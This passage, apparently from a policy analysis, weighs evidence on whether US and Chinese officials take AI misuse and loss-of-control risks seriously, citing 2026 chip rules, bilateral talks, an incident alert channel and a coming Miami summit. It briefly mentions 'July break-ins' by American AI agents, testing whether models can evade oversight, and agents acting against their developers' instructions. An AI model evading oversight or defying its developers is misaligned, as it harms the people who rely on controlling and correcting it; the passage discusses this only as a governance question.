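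One event did test Beijing's commitment a little. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to advanced chips and servers, including those that Chinese companies rent abroad. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports that two Chinese ministries objected. Xi could have suspended the AI talks in protest, but he called for more. This is slight evidence that he values the talks, or that he didn't want to endanger the trade truce, which lasts until 10 January 2027.

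China's record of which efforts it supports is consistent with wanting to keep its models private. It backed reviews of published research but did not sign the September call for mandatory testing and outside evaluators. However, the call was non-binding, and signing it would not have given outsiders access to any Chinese laboratory, so secrecy is only part of the explanation. China may have feared that the call would lead to binding rules, or seen no reason to sign when the United States hadn't.

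China's rejection of slower development doesn't show whether its officials believe the danger is real either. In the AI race model, a state that is behind may do best to race even when it expects a catastrophe to be very damaging, while the leader would do best to pause. Chinese officials could therefore believe what their framework says about loss of control and still dismiss a call to slow down from American companies that are ahead. They could also dismiss it because they think the danger is invented.

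The July break-ins reveal little about how China responds to evidence. The agents and their developers were American, so the Chinese government had nothing to admit and no company to discipline. It accepted a dialogue two months later, but the United States had proposed the alert system, and the two governments had been discussing guardrails since May. An incident involving a Chinese model would be a much better test.

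### What would overturn these verdicts?

The conclusion that American officials are concerned about misuse depends on what they do with their access to models. If records showed that they had examined dozens of models and never asked a developer to fix anything, the testing would look more like a formality. The conclusion would also be weaker if Commerce Department papers showed that the June order was only about foreign competition. It would be much stronger if officials kept a model from American users because of its hacking skills, since national advantage couldn't explain that decision.

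A single internal document could overturn the verdict on the United States for loss of control if it showed that Trump had read a classified estimate of the danger, accepted it and told his officials to prepare. His talk of a hoax would then not reflect what he believed. Without such a document, the best evidence against the verdict would be CAISI testing whether models can evade oversight, or the United States delaying a model that had done so. The incident channel would also be stronger evidence if it explicitly covered agents that act against their developers' instructions.

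The most useful evidence for the verdict on Chinese misuse would be the contents of China's security assessments. If they include tests for hacking and weapons, and regulators have held back a strong model for failing those tests, confidence in the verdict should rise well above 60%. If they cover only politics and pornography, the verdict should probably be reversed. For loss of control, good evidence of concern would be a binding rule that companies test powerful systems before using them internally, or Chinese participation in a joint test of an unreleased model. Private papers that describe "human control" as a slogan for foreign audiences would suggest that China underestimates the risk, but outsiders are unlikely to see them.

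The Miami summit in December could supply evidence about both governments. A state that saw no danger would find it inconvenient to accept guardrails that specified the tests, who would run them and what counted as a reportable incident, so accepting them would suggest that a government does see some danger. If the summit produces only another sentence in favour of human control, none of the four verdicts should change.
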